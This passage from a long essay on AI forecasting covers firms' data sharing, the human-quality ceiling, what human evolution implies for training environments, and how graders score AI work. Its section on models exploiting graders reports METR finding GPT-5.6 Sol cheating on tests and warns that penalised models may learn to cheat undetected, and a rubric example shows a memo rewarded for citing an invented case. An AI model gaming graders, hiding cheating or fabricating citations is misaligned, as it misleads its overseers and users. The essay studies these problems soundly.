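The recordings would total three hundred years, but each would cover only four months. They would show hundreds of managers hiring people and hundreds dealing with the results of earlier hires, but rarely the same manager doing both. If a decision's effects take three years to appear, a recording would almost never include both the decision and its effects. Efficient learning also can't make up for data that doesn't exist, such as data about kinds of work no person has ever done. The estimate of a few months is therefore much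 more convincing for bookkeeping than for running a company.

Companies may also refuse to share the recordings, because their private data protects them from competitors. Forethought expects most to share them anyway. An AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train an AI for that owner's exclusive use. Once one firm in a competitive industry has automated, the others would find it hard to keep refusing. But Forethought also gives an example in which firms do refuse. Three firms in the sandwich trade each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the trade's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the third firm takes $4 because everyone needs what it has. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less, so that firm would do better to refuse. The other two would then share $1, down from $2, so they have no reason to sell either.

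Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is, but overall it guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

### When human data runs out

Forethought also describes what might slow the explosion. Much recent progress has come from better data, and developers have improved their data largely by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. Beyond that ceiling, nobody can supply better examples, so AI would have to produce them by thinking for a long time, which uses scarce computing power.

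An expert can sometimes help a model past the ceiling by setting a problem that the expert can't solve but whose answer they can check. This works well for mathematical proofs but badly for research judgement, where checking that a choice was wise may be as hard as making it. So the ceiling is likely to matter most in work where environments are already scarce. But Forethought notes that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time, and if software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

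The other problem is what Forethought calls the paradigm tax. AI systems learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people. When AI invents a replacement, no such literature will exist. A good human researcher could learn the new design from one clear paper, but a system that needs thousands of varied examples could not. AI might therefore match people at today's research and then fall behind them again after its own discoveries. It could write the missing literature itself, at some expense, though models often learn less well from artificial data than from human data. Companies could avoid the expense by passing over promising ideas, but that would also slow progress.

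Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the loss of human data makes each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks. The total rises from five months to seven and a half, but the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

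This holds if the handicap stays about the same at each step. Forethought thinks it would, because no step above the ceiling can draw on the human stock of data. The handicap could still grow if each new technique were further from anything people had written about. In the example, though, acceleration would stop only if the handicap grew a great deal, so that the earlier step took one and a half times as long as it would have otherwise and the later step took six times as long. Forethought would be surprised if these effects more than doubled the length of the explosion.

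### AI research has to come first

All these estimates start from the moment when AI matches human AI researchers. Forethought says much less about how long it will take to get there, which it acknowledges was not the focus of the article. It also acknowledges that a lack of data might delay the moment significantly. Programming data is abundant, but much less data demonstrates good research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, developers may still face the difficulty of building environments for most parts of one occupation, AI research, before the estimates apply.

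Building environments for one occupation is still much less work than building them for a whole economy, and AI companies are unusually well placed to do it for AI research. The work happens on their own computers, so they can study where a model goes wrong. They also employ the experts who could demonstrate the skill or write a grader. Kokotajlo's 2,000 professionals would make much more progress on AI research alone than on every occupation at once.

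AI may not need to learn every part of the job either. By Forethought's definition it can match human researchers overall while remaining poor at the parts with little data. People would go on doing those parts. An AI working alone could get by through constant checking and a great deal of extra thought, and make up the lost time elsewhere with its speed and numbers. (This is also the best reply to Patel, who doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could invent that ability.)

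A reader who commented on Forethought's newsletter edition objected that research taste goes out of date as a field advances, and that keeping it current means learning from a small number of recent results. The reader therefore saw a good chance that an accelerating intelligence explosion would be difficult or impossible before AI learned about as efficiently as people do. If so, researchers would have to develop an efficient learner before the explosion that is supposed to produce it, at something closer to the ordinary pace.

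Forethought describes another obstacle, unrelated to data. Some algorithmic improvements work better in larger training runs, and computing power would hardly grow during the explosion. Forethought considers it very plausible that this alone could block the explosion. In that case AI would still speed up research somewhat, but the efficient learner might be many years away, and developers would have to keep building environments one field at a time.

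The length of the delay therefore depends far more on when AI matches human researchers than on how quickly the later steps follow. If AI reaches that point in 2029 and Forethought is right about the rest, AI could be doing most work in competitive industries a year or two later. But if developers can't find a way to train research judgement until 2045, the delay will have lasted nearly two decades, even if Forethought is right about everything that follows.

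## What human evolution shows about the environments intelligence needs

Human intelligence evolved in an environment that nobody designed. Our ancestors looked for food, avoided predators and competed with one another, and the intelligence they evolved also lets some of their descendants do algebra. If an undesigned environment was enough, developers who can choose theirs ought to find one that works without needing decades. Evolution is relevant to training environments because greghb and Karnofsky both thought that training would have to do what evolution did for the brain.

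Older versions of the argument concern AI in general. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom quote the roboticist Hans Moravec. He compared building AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom examine how much a simple objection weakens this reasoning. Ngo later raised the same objection about environments.

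### Why the human case is weak evidence

Only generally intelligent beings ask how general intelligence arose, so they will always find that their own environment was sufficient to produce it. Ngo concludes that the human case proves that suitable environments exist, but doesn't show that they are common, which the easy paths hypothesis requires them to be. Shulman and Bostrom compare two extremes, in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Intelligent observers would see that it had evolved on their own planet in either case.

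Any further evidence has to come from the details of our ancestral environment. Ngo thinks the human example would be stronger evidence that suitable environments are easy to build if we had examined that environment carefully and found nothing special about it. But he could easily list features that may have pushed our ancestors towards general intelligence: large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, a long childhood, teaching, detecting rule-breakers, nimble fingers, a versatile voice and sharp senses. If intelligence needed all of these at once, good training environments may be hard to design.

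A developer has an advantage over evolution in being able to choose an environment's features. If each of ten features occurred independently in half of all environments, all ten would occur together in about one environment in a thousand, but a developer who knew the list could include them all. Developers would still have difficulty with features that are hard to simulate, such as the free use of tools, and with any that nobody has thought of.

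Biologists can't yet list all the conditions that led to human intelligence. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, explain that brain size tripled between the australopiths, early relatives of humans who lived as early as about four million years ago, and modern humans. Because this happened in a single lineage, researchers can't find the cause by experiment or by comparing similar cases. They discuss a mathematical model that reproduces many aspects of the evolution of six human and near-human species. In this model, large brains evolve as a by-product of selection for fertility. A developer who wanted to copy the pressures that enlarged the human brain would not know which ones to include in a training environment.

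### Animals with free brains

Ngo uses a thought experiment to ask how common suitable environments are. In it, an animal species is given as many neurons as a human has, but its brain gets no larger or heavier and needs no energy. Its body stays the same, and only the structure and content of its brain evolve, for a hundred million years or so with no humans around. Almost any species would gain some narrow skills that are useful where it lives. The more common environments with easy paths to general intelligence are, the more species should also reach it.

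Ngo expects that most animal species would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary for communication to matter much, and even social species seem to gain little from language, since none has a rudimentary one. Most animals can't handle complex tools. Some species might soon exploit their neighbours so well that further intelligence would bring them little benefit.

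Ngo judges that elephants, for example, would not have become scientists even with extra neurons and more time. He doesn't base this on the fact that they never did, because if they had, they would be the ones asking why primates had not. He also warns that species are not independent samples. The result for chimpanzees would closely follow the result for humans, and even distant relatives may share something essential, such as sexual selection or the limited storage capacity of DNA, which might keep evolution from getting stuck on narrow skills. Training environments would not have these features by default, so success in many species would be weaker evidence for easy paths to intelligence than it seems.

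The experiment also has a bias in the other direction, because it removes the burden of a large brain but not the predators. In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman described a small animal with a 50% chance of dying every few months. If the interval is three months, the animal has about one chance in a thousand of surviving for thirty months, so a brain that needs that long to learn is nearly useless to it. A neural network doesn't face this risk during training. If most of Ngo's animals failed because they died young, rather than because their surroundings never rewarded language, we could learn little about AI from their failure.

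The long-finned pilot whale may come close to being a real case of the experiment. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) examined ten of these whales and estimated that they had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. That is almost twice the human number, yet pilot whales, which lack hands, have not developed technology, as Ngo would expect. But *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) disputes such counts. The 2014 study counted cells in samples and scaled up. The 2025 study uses a method that dissolves brain tissue and counts the cell nuclei, and from measurements of related hoofed animals it predicts only about 3 billion neurons for the pilot whale, against 16 billion for humans. If this prediction is right, pilot whales lack the human-like number of neurons that the experiment requires.

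### What other intelligent animals can show

Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort. What counts as such evidence depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Suppose a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for tails, which creates 100 times as many people, so the two factors cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

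The self-indication assumption almost settles the question in favour of intelligence evolving easily. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life rather than on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. The assumption raises the odds of easy evolution by the same factor, which is more than any fossil evidence could outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. A forecast of AI shouldn't depend on the assumption, because it also implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like them should be certain they live in one.

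Under self-sampling, the details of evolution matter. We would find every step our ancestors needed in our own past, however improbable it was. According to *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007), we can argue that a step was probable only if it happened off our ancestral line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can bend a wire into a hook to fetch food. These cases are good evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals was not wildly improbable.

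These cases don't show that the remaining steps to human-level intelligence were easy, since no other living species has taken them. This could be because the last step is hard, or because the first species to take it occupies the niche and drives out its rivals. In slides on the same question, Shulman adds that the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, in which case octopuses and humans would both have benefited from the same luck. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain might also resemble a chess program, which is impressive but can't be built up into general intelligence.

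For the last stretch, Shulman and Bostrom use a timing model from the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson. In this model, intelligence requires several "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they are spread fairly evenly over the habitable period, however improbable each one was. On these planets, the chance that all n steps finish within a given fraction of the period is that fraction raised to the power n. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that produce intelligence would have produced it this early. With a hundred, only about one in five billion would have.

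So there were probably few hard steps, and under the model, it is very unlikely that more than one of them came in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Carter also drew a less encouraging conclusion, that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve than most planets allow. If it usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history.

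Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". In the 2023 interview, Shulman went further and called the issue "not that important", partly because developers can skip any freak accident in the origin of cells or brains. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) cites one candidate, the merger of simple cells that led to complex ones, which the biochemist Nick Lane considers extremely unlikely to happen again. Developers don't need to repeat that merger, but they do need to supply an environment that rewards intelligence. If the one hard step was entering a niche that kept favoring greater intelligence, capable brains could be easy to evolve even though suitable environments are rare.

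### Language, technology and competition

Byrnes gave Ngo a reason to think that AI developers can skip this step as well. A speaker gains nothing from putting rich ideas into sounds unless listeners can interpret them, and listeners have no use for that ability until somebody speaks that way. A technological society likewise requires certain mental abilities, but those abilities bring little evolutionary advantage before the society exists. Byrnes suspected that chicken-and-egg problems like these were why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve. AI is being developed in a world that already has language and technology. Ngo agreed and edited his essay to reflect this.

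Shulman's account of human evolution supports Byrnes. Some primates fish for termites with sticks, and capuchin monkeys smash clams open with rocks, but they don't actively teach one another, and the group easily loses what one animal discovers. Small human populations can lose skills too, as the people of Tasmania lost some fishing techniques. At some point our ancestors began to accumulate techniques faster than they lost them. Each gain gave people more to learn from one another, which made larger brains more useful, and the larger brains produced further gains.

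If this is right, much of what made our environment special was the knowledge of the people in it, and developers already have a great deal of that knowledge as text. This is the best reason from human evolution to expect a short delay. The argument is weaker for knowledge that people pass on by working side by side, including much of research judgement and management.

Karnofsky guessed, more boldly, that most of what is interesting and challenging about our environment comes from competing with each other. If so, developers could let AI systems compete under a kind of natural selection, without reproducing details such as how our ancestors got their food. He expected this to need a lot of computing power.

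Studies of other animals suggest that food mattered more than this. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that brain size in primates was consistently associated with ecological factors, particularly diet, with some evidence for social life as a cause. In carnivores, the clearest association was with home range size. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) gives both factors a role. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* (2024) tested eleven variables in primates. The distance a species travels each day, a proxy for the difficulty of finding food, clearly predicted brain size. Population density, a proxy for social demands, was generally a weaker predictor, although it did about as well for one of the two regions.

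None of this refutes Karnofsky's guess, because brain size is a crude measure of intelligence. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also warn that causation may run the other way, because species that evolved large brains for some other reason may be able to live in larger groups. But the guess needs other support, and the most direct comes from experiments with competing AI agents.

In 2019, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). Hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the obstacles. The game went through six such phases, each giving the opposing team a new problem without the researchers having to write a new task. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes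 DeepMind's XLand, which extended the idea to a vast range of computer-generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. Each generation of agents learned partly from the best agent of the previous one. Without human demonstrations, the agents became competent at many games they had never practised.

Competition can therefore turn a simple rule into a long series of increasingly difficult tasks. But agents can only learn skills that matter in the world they compete in. The hide-and-seek agents learned to use ramps because their world contained them, and neither experiment rewarded proposing scientific theories. XLand's unfamiliar games also came from the same set of possible worlds and games as its training games. The experiments support Karnofsky's view that competition provides challenge, but they don't show how rich the surrounding world has to be.

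### The cost of simulating a world

If nobody knows which features of the world mattered, developers could in principle simulate all of it and let evolution run again. Cotra estimates 10⁴¹ operations for her evolution anchor by assuming that animals' nervous systems performed about 10²⁵ operations per second for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Tiny worms called nematodes account for much of this, since about 10²¹ may be alive at any time, each performing perhaps 10,000 operations per second.

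Shulman and Bostrom calculated how much computing power it would take to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons with a very simple model of each would require about 10³⁷ operations per second, and the most detailed models would raise this to 10⁴⁴. The fastest computer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶. If speeds grew tenfold every 6.7 years, as they assumed, the fastest computer would reach only about 10³¹ after a century. They expected engineers to avoid much of evolution's waste, but could not tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

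Both estimates cover the brains but not the world around them. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a simulation has to compute that too. A program learning Go needs only a simulated board, which takes almost no computation, but simulating a planet might take far more than simulating the brains on it. Sempere estimated that the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, while a £1.2 billion supercomputer built to simulate just the atmosphere performs 6 × 10¹⁶. He didn't know how detailed a world would have to be for intelligence to evolve.

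Cotra had assumed that running the model would cost more than running its environment. This is clearly true for text, and she noted that game-playing agents and the games they play used roughly similar amounts of computation. Kokotajlo checked whether it could also hold for a planet. If the brains take 10²⁵ operations per simulated second, another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would make no real difference to an estimate this rough. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the calculation is:

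4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁹ operations per second for each square metre

That comes to about 10¹² for each square of 10 by 10 metres, roughly the output of a high-end graphics card. Kokotajlo thought this was probably enough for detailed physics. A developer could also simulate a smaller planet, or use more of the computation where the animals are.

Sempere doubted that the simulated world could be divided so neatly into squares, because things move from one square to the next and the simulation has to handle every boundary. Concentrating computation around the animals uses more memory and makes it harder to keep the world consistent. Running parts of the simulation in parallel is also difficult when many agents affect one another and their surroundings. Kokotajlo conceded that the run might take decades even on sufficient hardware, but said he was only asking whether that amount of computation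 would work. Sempere replied that, in that case, the amount of computation could no longer be used to predict a date.

Small animals are also a problem for the computing budget, because dividing it among 10²¹ nematodes leaves only several thousand operations per second to simulate each worm's surroundings. Kokotajlo calculated that giving every worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, but he doubted that worms mattered that much. If only some ten billion human-sized creatures need detailed surroundings, each gets about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, enough for nearly photorealistic simulation.

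Observer selection could further increase the amount of computation needed. If a planet like Earth produces human-level intelligence only one time in a thousand, developers would need about a thousand runs on average, which would raise the total from 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁴⁴.

Kokotajlo said that none of this changed his forecast much, because he had treated the evolution anchor only as a loose upper bound. It matters more to anyone who thinks developers could rerun evolution if they failed to work out which environment to build. A full rerun would take far too much compute to serve as a fallback. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a close copy of nature, and it would also take much less compute. To build one, developers would have to know which parts of nature they could leave out.

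## Whether success can be graded when a task has no clear right answer

Natural selection favored animals that survived and had offspring, without anyone having to design a test. An AI developer has to supply a grader for every task, which is easiest when judging a piece of work takes much less effort than producing it.

### Checking and doing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard various tasks are to do with how hard their results are to check. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidate numbers, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Checking can also be harder. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

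Developers can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests saves an engineer from reading every line of a program. Someone has to write the key or the tests once, and a grader can then use them on millions of attempts.

The tasks below run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Task | Available check | What the check can miss |
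|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step | Whether the theorem was worth proving |
| Computer program | Tests that run in seconds or minutes | Untested faults; code that nobody else can maintain |
| Legal memo | A lawyer's reading, or a model with a list of criteria | Mistakes that the reader doesn't think to look for |
| Research direction | Experts' opinions now, results years later | What the alternatives would have produced |
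| Management decision | Colleagues' opinions now, the firm's results later | Luck, and what would have happened otherwise |

How a task can be graded depends partly on the form of the answer. A proof assistant can check only proofs written in a formal language, so proofs written for human readers need human graders. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes experts who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs by AI models. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The graders accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, but some answers were borderline.

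Wei proposes verifier's law, a stronger version of Karpathy's claim about verifiability: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easiest to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the grader can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like this by proposing solutions, measuring them and improving the best ones.

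Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed. But he says a benchmark without the first four of these properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore cover mostly checkable tasks, and we can't infer from them how AI would have done on the others. greghb made the same complaint about past purchases of data.

### Fourteen months of FrontierMath

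Mathematics shows how quickly AI can improve when its answers can be checked. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, most of the people who wrote Tier 4 problems were professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each did several weeks of research and condensed the result into a question that a program could mark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the model submits a short piece of code that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

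When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%, and its publisher suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and solved the only problem that no AI had solved before.

These scores come from different versions of the test, so corrections may explain part of the rise, but they can't explain the earlier part, which came on the original problems. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on those, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems then in use, which might have given its models an advantage, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved a smaller share of those problems (25%) than of the ones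 OpenAI couldn't see (55%).

A problem whose solution is easy to check can still be too hard for models, and even a perfect grader doesn't help a model that fails every attempt. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ask models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that no mathematician has settled. The models must write their proofs for Lean, a proof assistant, so the grading is about as reliable as grading gets. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). This doesn't contradict verifier's law, which covers only tasks that are possible to solve, but it shows that the law doesn't predict when models will solve them.

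### Mistakes in answer keys and tests

Graders make many mistakes even in mathematics and programming. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the collection. Experts had written and vetted all the problems. QbitAI reports that OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Two AI models then helped find suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one.

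Programming tests have similar faults. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, after three experts had examined each candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI had chosen these tasks because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the 500.

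The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case the test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail by choosing another name. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The leading models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some broken tasks even if only 200 were broken. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs,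 and engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4% of the set.

How a faulty test affects training depends on the fault. A test that rejects every correct repair wastes a task, because all the attempts get the same score. A test that accepts only one function name does more harm, because it rewards the model for guessing or remembering the name. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 doing something similar on a task whose hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for. The model recalled the setting from the software's published release notes. A lax test is worse than either, because it rewards unfinished work.

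Grading against a correct answer key can also reward poor reasoning. The mathematician Jay Pantone wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. According to QbitAI, he said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. If a shortcut had produced the right number, the grader would have given it the full point.

### Models that exploit the grader

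Reward hacking turns a rare loophole in a grader into a regular source of high scores. Once a model finds the loophole in a few attempts, training may lead the model to use it in many more. The same loophole might not matter much with a human worker who never notices it.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test set-up or used a method that the task forbade. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts.

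| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

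METR was only measuring the model, but a training system that failed to detect the cheating would reward it as success. If developers penalise the cheating they detect, the model may stop cheating or may learn to cheat without being detected, and developers can't tell which from the scores alone. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

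### Work that passes the tests but isn't good enough

A model can also pass the tests without cheating and still do poor work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large software projects. Its code passed the human programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready for the project to use. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of those four, about a third of the time the original tasks took. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation.

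That is a small sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects themselves. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improves on both points. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a program, and merging one adds it to the official version.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by AI models without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

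The models had one try each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested dated from 2025. There were some signs that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that led the field at release.

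The 68% figure is as informative as the result for AI. If experts reject about a third of the changes their own projects once accepted, their judgments can't be a perfect standard for a grader either. Much of their disagreement is about final polish, since they judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance. Even with this much disagreement, a grader can still separate good work from bad by averaging over many pieces of work.

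Several shortcomings that both studies found, such as missing documentation and untidy code, are easy for a reader to recognise but hard to write a test for. METR pointed out that if language models could judge these shortcomings well enough to guide training, the gap between passing tests and doing good work would be less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

### Grading without an answer key

One method is to learn from people's choices. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a preference model learns to give each answer a score that predicts which one they would choose. In the usual formula, if the answers score a and b, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

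1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%, and equal scores give 50%. After training on many comparisons, the preference model can grade new answers without a human rater. Cotra's customer-service example works this way. Nobody has to define a good answer, which is useful when people recognise quality more easily than they can describe it. But the preference model also learns the raters' weaknesses. If they tend to choose longer or more confident answers, the preference model will score such answers higher, and the model in training will learn to write them.

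A second method compares the model's work with an expert's. A reviewer might read two legal memos for the same client, without knowing which one a lawyer wrote, and choose the better one. In OpenAI's GDPval, a set of tasks written by professionals, trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole, which OpenAI calls resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Reviewers can measure performance reliably this way, but reinforcement learning needs scores for far more attempts than they could read. A language model can make the comparison instead, using the expert's work as a reference, though somewhat less accurately.

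The third method grades answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. Each criterion has a weight and belongs to one of four categories: essential (facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid), important (reasoning and completeness), optional (style or extra depth) and pitfall (common mistakes). The best version of the method improved scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by more than a quarter compared with training on a judge's single overall mark. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the result is better evidence that models learn to satisfy rubrics than that patients would get better advice.

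Rubrics can help even where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research that combined exact scores for closed problems with rubric scores for open questions, which worked better than either kind of score alone. Other researchers wrote rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a grader would miss if it saw only the final answer. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use subject experts to guide the rubrics. "Dense" means that the model gets more informative feedback than one verdict at the end. This partly addresses Karpathy's complaint that a pass-or-fail score carries very little information.

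### One rubric, step by step

Suppose a client wants to end a supply contract because deliveries keep arriving late. The contract allows this only after the client has sent a written warning and given the supplier 30 days to improve, and the client has sent no warning. A lawyer writes a rubric for grading memos on whether the client can end the contract now, with illustrative weights that add up to 20. A judge model then reads two memos and decides which criteria each one meets.

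| Criterion | Category | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the warning and the 30 days | Essential | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Concludes that the client can't end the contract yet | Essential | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Applies the clause to the delivery dates | Important | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answers the argument that the client accepted late deliveries without complaint | Important | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fits on two pages | Optional | 2 | 2 | 2 |
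| **Total** | | **20** | **16** | **20** |

The score is the total divided by 20, so memo A gets 0.80 and memo B gets 1.00. Memo A is careful work that overlooks one argument. Memo B deals with that argument in one sentence, which claims the courts have rejected it and cites a case that doesn't exist. The judge looks for an answer to the argument, finds one and awards the four points.

If these are the only two attempts, their average score is 0.90. Memo A is 0.10 below the average and memo B is 0.10 above it, so training makes the model more likely to invent cases.

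The lawyer can add a pitfall that subtracts 10 points for citing a case that doesn't exist. Memo B's score then falls to 0.50, if the judge can search a legal database. The model might next cite real cases that have little to do with the argument, and the judge would have to read them to catch this. Each fix makes grading slower and more expensive, and covers only problems someone has noticed.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on why checking is harder than it looks, makes a similar point about household goods. It predicts that close research into almost any object in the house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, would reveal flaws that make life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Similarly, a client who reads a bad memo, or a lawyer who writes a rubric for it,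 may not know to look for its flaws.

### How accurate a grader has to be

A grader that makes mistakes may still be good enough for training, depending on how often the model does good work. Suppose it accepts every good attempt and, by mistake, 2% of the bad ones. If g is the share of attempts that are good, the share of accepted attempts that are good is

g ÷ (g + 0.02 × (1 − g))

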